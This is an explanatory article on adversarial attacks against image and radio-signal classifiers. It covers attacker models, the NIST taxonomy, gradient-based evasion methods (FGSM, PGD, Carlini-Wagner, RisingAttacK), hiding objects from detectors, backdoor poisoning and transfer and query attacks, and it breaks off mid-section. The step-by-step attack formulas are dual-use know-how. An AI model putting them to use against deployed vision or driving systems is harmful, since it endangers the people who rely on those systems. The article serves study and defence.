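# Adversarial attacks on image and radio-signal classifiers

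## What are image and radio-signal classifiers, and how can they be attacked?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "cat". A radio-signal classifier takes a short recording of a radio signal and returns a label such as the scheme the transmitter used to encode its data. Most modern classifiers of both kinds are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from training on labelled examples. They work well on inputs that resemble those examples, but can fail badly when someone manipulates an input or the training examples to make them fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

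### What a classifier computes

An input reaches a classifier as a vector x, a list of numbers of fixed length. The classifier is a function f(x, θ) that turns this list into another list, with one score for each class. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. The label is the class with the highest score:

label(x) = arg max over k of f_k(x, θ)

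where f_k is the score of class k. The last step of the network usually rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one, and people then read them as probabilities. A road-sign classifier might return 0.7 for "stop", 0.2 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "yield", which makes the label "stop".

Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. That measure is the loss, L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class: about 0.36 in the example if the sign really is a stop sign, and about 1.6 if it is a speed-limit sign. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A training program takes a batch of labelled examples, computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small step against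 its slope:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x, y)

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this, typically many thousands of times, until the loss stops falling.

The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input x, which can be computed with the same calculus used to train the model. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and use this gradient to find which way to change each number in x to increase the loss. Most attack algorithms for trained models start from this gradient or an estimate of it.

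### Pixels and I/Q samples

Nothing in the mathematics so far depends on what the numbers in x stand for. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran some of their attacks on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, used RML2016.10a, a public set of 220,000 computer-generated radio recordings. Side by side, one input from each looks like this:

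| | Handwritten digit (MNIST) | Radio recording (RML2016.10a) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of x | 784 numbers | 256 numbers |
| What they record | brightness of each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1 | 128 in-phase and 128 quadrature values |
| Classes | the 10 digits | 11 modulations |

A radio transmitter sends data by varying a wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (how far along its cycle it is at a given instant). A receiver can record both as a pair of numbers called in-phase and quadrature, or I/Q. For amplitude A and phase φ, I = A cos φ and Q = A sin φ. Each I/Q sample is therefore a point on a plane, and a recording is a sequence of these points.

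Modulation is the rule that turns data into amplitudes and phases. QPSK, a common digital modulation, uses four phases at one amplitude, so each symbol carries two bits. 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase and carries four bits per symbol. A modulation classifier must infer from 128 noisy points which rule the transmitter used.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, measures how noisy the points are. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The SNR is 0 dB when the two powers are equal, 10 dB when the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and −10 dB when it is a tenth as strong. RML2016.10a covers 20 levels from −20 dB, where the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power, to 18 dB, where it has about 63 times the noise's power. Decibels also measure the strength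 of an attack. If an attacker's added signal is at −10 dB relative to the legitimate one, it has a tenth of the legitimate signal's power at the receiver.

Image classifiers recognize road signs for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars, compare faces at identity checks, and pick out vehicles or people in drone pictures. Many of these applications use an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and classifies the object.

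Radio-signal classifiers have less familiar uses. In spectrum sharing, a device listens to a frequency band and classifies it as busy or free before transmitting. In device identification, a model recognises a particular transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024) examines attacks on this kind of identification for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology for sensors and meters. In signals intelligence, an eavesdropper must identify the modulation of an unknown transmission before decoding it.

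In that last use, unusually, the "attacker" is a party trying to keep its communications private and the "victim" is the interceptor. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) is about using adversarial attacks this way, to avoid modulation detection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) describe the same aim as hiding a signal from eavesdroppers while the intended receiver can still decode it.

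### Goal, knowledge and access

A claim that a classifier can be fooled means little unless it specifies the attacker. Security researchers therefore describe attackers by their goals, knowledge and access to the system.

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any error, such as labelling the stop sign as a speed-limit sign or a bird. A targeted attack aims for one chosen error. Sadeghi and Larsson give the example of making the classifier label a QPSK signal as AM-DSB, an analogue modulation. Targeted attacks are generally harder because fewer wrong answers count as success. Biggio and Roli (2017) use the term differently in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade. They reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users, and call an attack that aims at a particular wrong class "error-specific".

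A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks to find the worst outcome a defender could face. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and may see only the model's outputs. Intermediate cases, often called grey-box, include an attacker who knows the type of network but not its training data. Biggio and Roli reasonably object to the claim that some attacks need no knowledge at all, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. Such an attacker can gather similar data, train a surrogate model, carry out a white-box attack on it, and hope that the result also fools the target.

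An attacker targeting a radio-signal classifier may need to know about more than the model. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, 2020) varies what the attacker knows about the classifier, the transmitted signal, and the channel, which is the path between attacker and receiver that weakens and distorts signals. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the model may not know how the channel will change a perturbation before it reaches the receiver.

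An attacker's access is what the attacker can alter or use. It may be the input to a finished model, some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, the source code of the training program, or only the ability to submit queries and read the answers. Many image classifiers have a public interface where a customer can upload any picture. Adesina and colleagues point out that a radio attacker usually has no such interface and cannot write directly into the receiver's input. The attacker must transmit a signal and infer the classifier's decisions from how the other party behaves, for example from whether it goes on to use the band. Any surrogate model the attacker trains therefore learns from data that has already passed through a channel.

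The description of an attack also includes limits on how much the attacker can change the input. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, and the classifier would be correct to label it a speed-limit sign. Researchers therefore cap the distance between the original input and the altered one, and keep each pixel within its legal range. Biggio and Roli recommend reporting a classifier's accuracy as a curve over rising attack strength, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on clean inputs may see its accuracy collapse sooner under attack.

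### The NIST classification

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common terminology for these attacks. It categorizes attacks on predictive systems, which include classifiers, separately from attacks on generative systems such as chatbots. For predictive systems, it sorts attacks by the property they violate. An integrity violation makes the model produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, an availability breakdown makes the service useless or slow for everybody, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. Its main classes of attack on these systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

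An evasion attack alters the input of a trained model to cause an error, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that the changes were hard to see, yet AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered photograph they displayed "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Sadeghi and Larsson found that a perturbation about as strong as the background noise could make a radio modulation classifier mislabel every signal. Their simulation favoured the attacker, who knew the model and the exact signal and could align the perturbation with it sample by sample.

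A poisoning attack interferes with training. NIST classifies poisoning that degrades the model overall as an attack on availability. Poisoning that causes errors chosen by the attacker but leaves ordinary performance intact is an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues describe BadNets, a 2017 attack that added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch. This is called a backdoor, and in a well-known example, a model classifies a stop sign with such a mark as a speed-limit sign. Radio researchers took up the idea quickly. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) cites a 2019 paper on Trojan attacks, another name for backdoors, against wireless signal classification.

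Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. Biggio and Roli mention attacks on face recognition that reconstruct users' face templates, the stored data that the system compares with a new photograph. Radio-signal classifiers are open to membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. The *Channel-Aware* paper cites a 2020 study that carried out this attack over the air.

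NIST also classes model extraction as a privacy attack. The attacker submits queries to learn the model's architecture or parameters, or to build a working imitation. Vassilev and colleagues follow the field in using "privacy" for secrets about models as well as people, though traditional computer security would call extraction a breach of confidentiality. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker who has recovered the model can then attack it with white-box methods.

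The NIST scheme also includes attacks outside these three classes. It counts energy-latency attacks, which use queries to tie up a model's computing resources, as attacks on availability. Biggio and Roli's corresponding 2017 table listed no availability attacks on a trained model. NIST also has a supply-chain category for models and components that are already poisoned when a supplier delivers them.

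### From spam filters to deep networks

Attacks on machine learning are older than the neural networks that recognise photographs. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest work to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. Spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes, the first to come under attack. A simple spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a message could get past such filters and stay readable with a few well-chosen changes, such as misspelling the words with the worst weights and adding some innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, and when filters learned to extract the text, the spammers covered the images with noise patterns.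 Poisoning attacks also date from this period, with attacks in 2006 on software that generated signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters.

Nonlinear classifiers can also be evaded, though some researchers at first hoped that more complicated models would be safer. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. But that same year, Biggio and co-workers used the gradient to evade nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks. They reasoned that the gradient identifies the features that matter, however complicated the function is.

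Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks, also in 2013, while studying what the networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible. On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by networks trained on entirely different data. The paper gave adversarial examples their name, and so much work followed that many authors now date the whole field to 2014. Biggio and Roli criticized this mistake in 2017, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) were still correcting it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.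 Research on attacks against radio classifiers started later. The modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson successfully attacked in 2018 dated only from 2016, and in 2020 Adesina and colleagues still described research on attacks in wireless communications as being at an early stage.

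## How does an attacker compute a change that fools an image classifier?

An attacker who knows a classifier's parameters starts with an image x that it labels correctly and looks for a perturbation δ, with one number for each number in x, that gives x + δ a wrong label. There are two common ways to state this as a mathematical problem. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t:

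minimise ‖δ‖, subject to label(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the perturbation's size, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. For a non-targeted attack, the first condition becomes label(x + δ) ≠ y.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead fix the size in advance and look for the most damaging perturbation within it:

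maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first version measures the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. The second suits comparisons between classifiers, because a tester can set ε and count how many images still get the right label. Deep networks are too complicated to solve either problem exactly, so attackers use approximate searches, and a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that an attack can only give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof.

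### How large is a change?

Most work measures the size of a change in one of three ways. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. One attacker could change every number by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale. Another could turn a single black pixel white.

| Measure | What it records | Faint change everywhere | One pixel, black to white |
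|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any number | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | square root of the summed squares of the changes (its square is the total energy) | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |

The two changes are almost equal in L2 but very different in the other measures. An attacker under an L∞ limit will make faint changes everywhere, while an attacker under an L0 limit will make strong changes in a few places.

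None of the three measures matches human perception well. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, though hardly anyone would notice. A change that is invisible on gravel may be obvious on a blue sky. Large limits can also make a test meaningless. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.7. With any limit above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. The measures also assume that the attacker can set each pixel value directly, but some attackers can only alter the object in front of the camera.

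### A linear example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a linear classifier how changes too small to see can have a large effect. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If s is positive the label is class A, and otherwise it is class B. Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each input by at most 8/255. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 8/255 wherever the weight is positive and adds 8/255 wherever it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.00157. That is tiny, but all the changes push in the same direction:

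aligned perturbation: 3,072 × 0.00157 ≈ 4.8

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

random signs: √3,072 × 0.00157 ≈ 0.09

The aligned shift is larger than the random one by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned shift is εmn, while the random one grows only with the square root of n. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which raises the ratio to about 388.

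Suppose the classifier converts its score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2.4 then gives class A a probability of 92%. The aligned perturbation lowers the score by 4.8, to −2.4, and the probability to 8%. A random perturbation of typical size would leave the probability between 91% and 93%. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the aligned attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a limit of 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

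### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is roughly so:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The gradient now plays the part of the weights. Under an L∞ limit, the perturbation that increases this approximation most moves every number by the full ε in the direction of its slope. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

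x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the signs, and adds or subtracts ε at each pixel accordingly. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label t and subtracts ε times the sign to lower that loss. Either way, the attack needs only one gradient calculation.

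With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, FGSM caused a maxout network (a deep network built from linear pieces) to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph, using an ε equal to the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

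The method uses the slope of the loss at x for the whole distance, so where the loss curves, the full step can miss an adversarial example that lies within the limit.

### Projected gradient descent

An obvious improvement is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and co-workers introduced this refinement of FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues studied it in detail under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is:

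x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the image back within the limits. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, Π sets it back to the limit, and it does the same for numbers outside the range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues begin from a random point within the limit. In their hardest test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 20 steps of size 2 with an ε of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale.

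An uphill search like this can get stuck on a minor peak. To find out how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The searches ended on many peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes only from the networks they tested, and they accept that much higher isolated peaks may exist.

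PGD's advantage over FGSM is clearest on networks trained to resist attack. One such network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. The error can be much larger. Some networks that Mądry and colleagues trained only on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

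### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest perturbation. The condition label(x + δ) = t is awkward for a gradient method, because a label either changes or does not and so has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the condition with a penalty, adding the loss for the target label to the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner kept this idea but tested seven penalties, and chose the following for their L2 attack:

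minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max( max over k ≠ t of Z_k(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_k is the raw score for class k, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. With κ = 0, the penalty becomes zero once the target's score matches the highest other score, and the search can then work mainly on making δ smaller. A positive κ makes the search continue until the target's score exceeds the others by at least κ.

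The penalty works much better with raw scores than with probabilities. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the target's probability is close to zero and barely responds to small changes in the image. Near the adversarial example, it responds strongly. In one measurement, the average gradient grew from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so no single value of c worked well throughout. On handwritten digits with random targets, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 44% of attempts when the penalty used probabilities and on all of them when the same penalty used raw scores.

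They keep the pixels within range through a substitution:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the search can vary v freely. For each value of c, the program runs up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent. It then adjusts c and repeats to find the smallest c that still produces the target label, because a larger c makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. Finally, the program rounds every pixel to a whole brightness level. Earlier studies could mostly ignore rounding because their perturbations were larger.

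The other two measures needed different procedures. L∞ depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent alternates between pixels, reducing the change to one while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fit under it. For L0, they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributed least, and repeat until the attack fails. An older L0 method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, adds pixels to the set it changes instead of removing them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes it as a greedy algorithm that repeatedly alters the most influential pixel. The standard version searches over pairs of pixels, which would take about 2³⁶ operations per step for a large photograph.

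Carlini and Wagner compared their L∞ attack with FGSM and with the repeated version of it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The figures are the average L∞ size of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets:

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Repeated FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
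| Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

One brightness step is about 0.004, so an attacker who will accept any wrong label gains nothing from the more elaborate methods. The methods differ more in targeted attacks, where FGSM almost always fails. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each image, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.0092 and repeated FGSM needed 0.0078, so their claim that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones is slightly too strong. Their attack is also about ten times slower than repeated FGSM, though neither takes more than a few minutes per image.

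### RisingAttacK

Recent attacks have more demanding goals. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) describes RisingAttacK, a white-box attack from North Carolina State University that controls a network's K highest-ranked labels and their order. With K = 3, for example, an attacker might make the network label a picture of a cat as "car", "tree" and "table", in that order. This could matter for systems that use a ranked list, and it defeats a simple check on whether the top label has changed.

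RisingAttacK repeats the following steps 30 or 60 times:

1. It approximates the network's raw scores near the current image as linear: Z(x + δ) ≈ Z(x) + Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a table holding the slope of every score with respect to every pixel value.
2. It turns the desired ranking into linear inequalities ("car" above "tree", "tree" above "table", "table" above everything else) and condenses the 1,000 scores into a much shorter list so that the problem is manageable.
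3. It applies a singular value decomposition to the slopes of these inequalities. This yields a small set of perpendicular directions in the space of images, the right singular vectors, which affect the ranking.
4. It finds the smallest combination of those directions that satisfies the inequalities, trims the most extreme 0.5% of the pixel changes, and updates the image.

The search first takes the shortest route from the current image to the desired ranking. Once it succeeds, it measures distance from the original image instead, to shrink the perturbation. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) had already used the singular vectors of a network's hidden layers to build perturbations that each work on many images.

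Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with five random target lists for each K. The four networks were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and DEiT-B. They compared it with QuadAttacK, their own group's earlier method. These are some of the results at 60 rounds:

| Network and K | Success: RisingAttacK | Success: QuadAttacK | L2 size: RisingAttacK | L2 size: QuadAttacK |
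|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, K = 1 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.61 | 1.44 |
| ResNet-50, K = 20 | 83.1% | 83.4% | 3.75 | 10.09 |
| ResNet-50, K = 30 | 66.4% | 20.8% | 7.03 | 11.81 |
| ViT-B, K = 5 | 57.1% | 99.8% | 1.17 | 3.64 |
| ViT-B, K = 30 | 95.3% | 32.7% | 9.73 | 9.67 |

(The paper's tables appear to have the L1 and L2 headings swapped, since an L1 size can never be smaller than the L2 size of the same perturbation.)

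For K = 20 on ResNet-50, RisingAttacK and QuadAttacK succeed about equally often, but RisingAttacK needs little more than a third of the L2 change. Its average L∞ size there is 0.028, just under the 8/255 that researchers commonly treat as the limit of visibility. For K = 30, RisingAttacK succeeds far more often. The claim that it "consistently surpasses" QuadAttacK is harder to accept, because it depends on a combined score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. On ViT-B with K = 5, RisingAttacK fails on 43% of attempts and QuadAttacK on almost none, yet the score is 1.76 to 1 in RisingAttacK's favor. Paniagua and colleagues note that perturbation sizes are comparable only when success rates are similar. RisingAttacK is also slow for long lists, taking about 43 seconds per image on ViT-B with K = 30, compared with 5 for QuadAttacK.

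### From classifiers to object detectors

North Carolina State University's press release on RisingAttacK, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, describes two pictures that look the same to people, but the AI recognizes a car in only one. It also mentions pedestrians, traffic signals and autonomous vehicles. The RisingAttacK paper tested only classifiers, which give one ranked list of labels for the whole picture. A vehicle needs an object detector to find cars and pedestrians on a road, and attacking a detector requires solving a different problem.

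A detector proposes a large number of candidate boxes, typically thousands. Each has a position, a confidence that it contains an object, and a set of class scores. The software then discards boxes below a confidence threshold τ and merges those that overlap. An attacker may want to hide an object, change its label or make the detector report an object that is not there. To hide a car, the attacker can take the set B of candidate boxes that overlap it and solve:

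minimise the sum over j in B of max(0, s_j(x + δ) − τ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where s_j is the confidence of box j. The sum is zero when every box falls to the threshold or below. PGD works here with one change: the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient, because the aim is to lower the sum. For a wrong label, the attacker replaces the confidence with the loss for the target class on the same boxes, and for a phantom object the attacker raises the confidence of boxes over empty road.

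Hiding an object from a detector is usually harder than fooling a classifier, because one box scoring above the threshold is enough for a detection. The attack must lower the scores of all the overlapping boxes together, since lowering one may leave its neighbour above the threshold. The merging step also has no useful gradient, so attackers usually work with the candidate boxes before they are merged.

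### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples occupy rare "pockets" among the possible images, which random sampling would almost never hit. Many researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make training easier, and when the input has thousands of dimensions, near-linearity is enough to produce the effect in the worked example above.

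There is good evidence for this view. FGSM works even though it is based on an assumption of linearity, and simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the raw scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches rather than the scattered points predicted by the "pockets" theory. They also tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Carlini and Wagner, using their own attack, found that the target class's raw score rose almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9.

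*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method computes exactly where the pieces meet along a line between two images. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation, but the result rules out only the strict version, in which both images lie on one linear piece. The argument that small changes add up requires only that the function rise at a fairly steady rate, which it can do while crossing many pieces, as Carlini and Wagner's correlation suggests.

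Training produces weights that an attacker can easily exploit, and linearity does not explain why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the cause is in the data, because images contain "non-robust features", patterns that people do not notice but that do predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps it predict the label, including these, so an attacker can fool it by altering them without visibly changing the picture.

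In the key experiment, the experimenters alter each training picture until an ordinary network assigns it another class, then label it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though any person would still see a dog. They train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary ones. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts, the new network generalises to the original data. When the target classes were chosen at random, only the non-robust features could have taught it anything useful about the labels. This suggests that the perturbations contained features that help to identify real cats, not just quirks of the first network. The reverse experiment supports the same view, since networks trained in the ordinary way on pictures that retained only robust features became considerably more resistant to attack.

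Later papers accept these experiments but dispute what they mean. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are fragments of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than unfamiliar statistical patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of usefulness, which is whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations of images from non-robust features alone. It concludes that they fail this test and so are less useful than ordinary features.

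*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts that some adversarial examples use non-robust features but argues that others are "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The difference matters to an attacker who cannot see the target's parameters. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same predictive features, so a perturbation that exploits those features has a good chance of fooling both. There is no similar reason to expect this when the perturbation exploits a blind spot in one network's weights.

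## What can an attacker do who can only query the model?

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all use the gradient, which depends on parameters that most owners of commercial models keep secret. An attacker without the parameters can attack a surrogate model and submit the resulting image to the target, which is called a transfer attack. The attacker can also submit images to the target and work out a perturbation from its outputs.

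### Transfer attacks

The surrogate can be a public network for a similar task or one that the attacker trains on the target's outputs. With a public network, the attacker does not query the target before submitting the finished adversarial example.

The attack works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses, such as a reliance on the same non-robust features. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that found that different models' decision boundaries (the surfaces in the space of images where the label changes) also partly coincide. They also cite Demontis and co-workers, who found that transfer depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

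A strong attack on the surrogate can transfer badly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings, with 1,000 photographs and an L∞ limit of 16/255. The results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and show the share of adversarial examples that each network mislabelled. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like the surrogate, while ViT is a vision transformer, with a very different architecture.

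| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Repeated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| Momentum, with image blocks shuffled and rotated | 99.0% | 96.8% | 54.3% |

Repeated FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than a single step, because the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that other networks lack. Momentum reduces this overfitting. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and moves in the direction of the total:

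g ← μg + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(g)

Here μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁ (the sum of the gradient's absolute values) gives each step a similar weight. Directions that recur build up in g, while those that appear only once tend to cancel out.

Computing the gradient on resized, shifted or rotated copies of the image helps for a similar reason, because the perturbation then cannot depend on the exact position of every pixel. OPS, the most successful method of this kind in the benchmark, combines many such changes with random perturbations and fooled ViT 90.6% of the time.

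An ensemble attack uses several surrogates, so the perturbation has to exploit something they have in common. When Wang and colleagues replaced the surrogate ResNet-50 with four convolutional networks, the momentum attack's success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin, another transformer. The benchmark's overall averages exaggerate the benefit because they include the surrogates.

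These figures are for non-targeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit. Targeted transfer is harder. After 300 steps per image, L2T, a method that learns which combination of image changes to use, produced the chosen label in 80.5% of attempts against VGG-16 and 41.5% against ViT. The benchmark also mainly measures transfer between architectures. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from transfer between datasets and between tasks, such as from classification to object detection. An attack on a company's private model may have to transfer across all three.

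Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it resists attack, can make other models easier to attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 networks and found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transferred to other models better than those made on ordinary ones. A company that publishes a robust model may therefore give attackers a better surrogate.

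### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns its scores, the attacker can calculate the loss for any image and measure its slope directly. To find the slope for one number in the image, the attacker submits two copies, one with that number slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

The symbol eᵢ stands for a change to the i-th number alone, and h is the size of the change. For the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour picture, the cost is:

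one gradient: 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries

twenty steps of PGD: 20 × 6,144 = 122,880 queries

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, twenty steps would take about six million.

Attackers can save most of these queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random direction u. One pair of queries gives the slope along u, and the attacker combines the results from q such directions:

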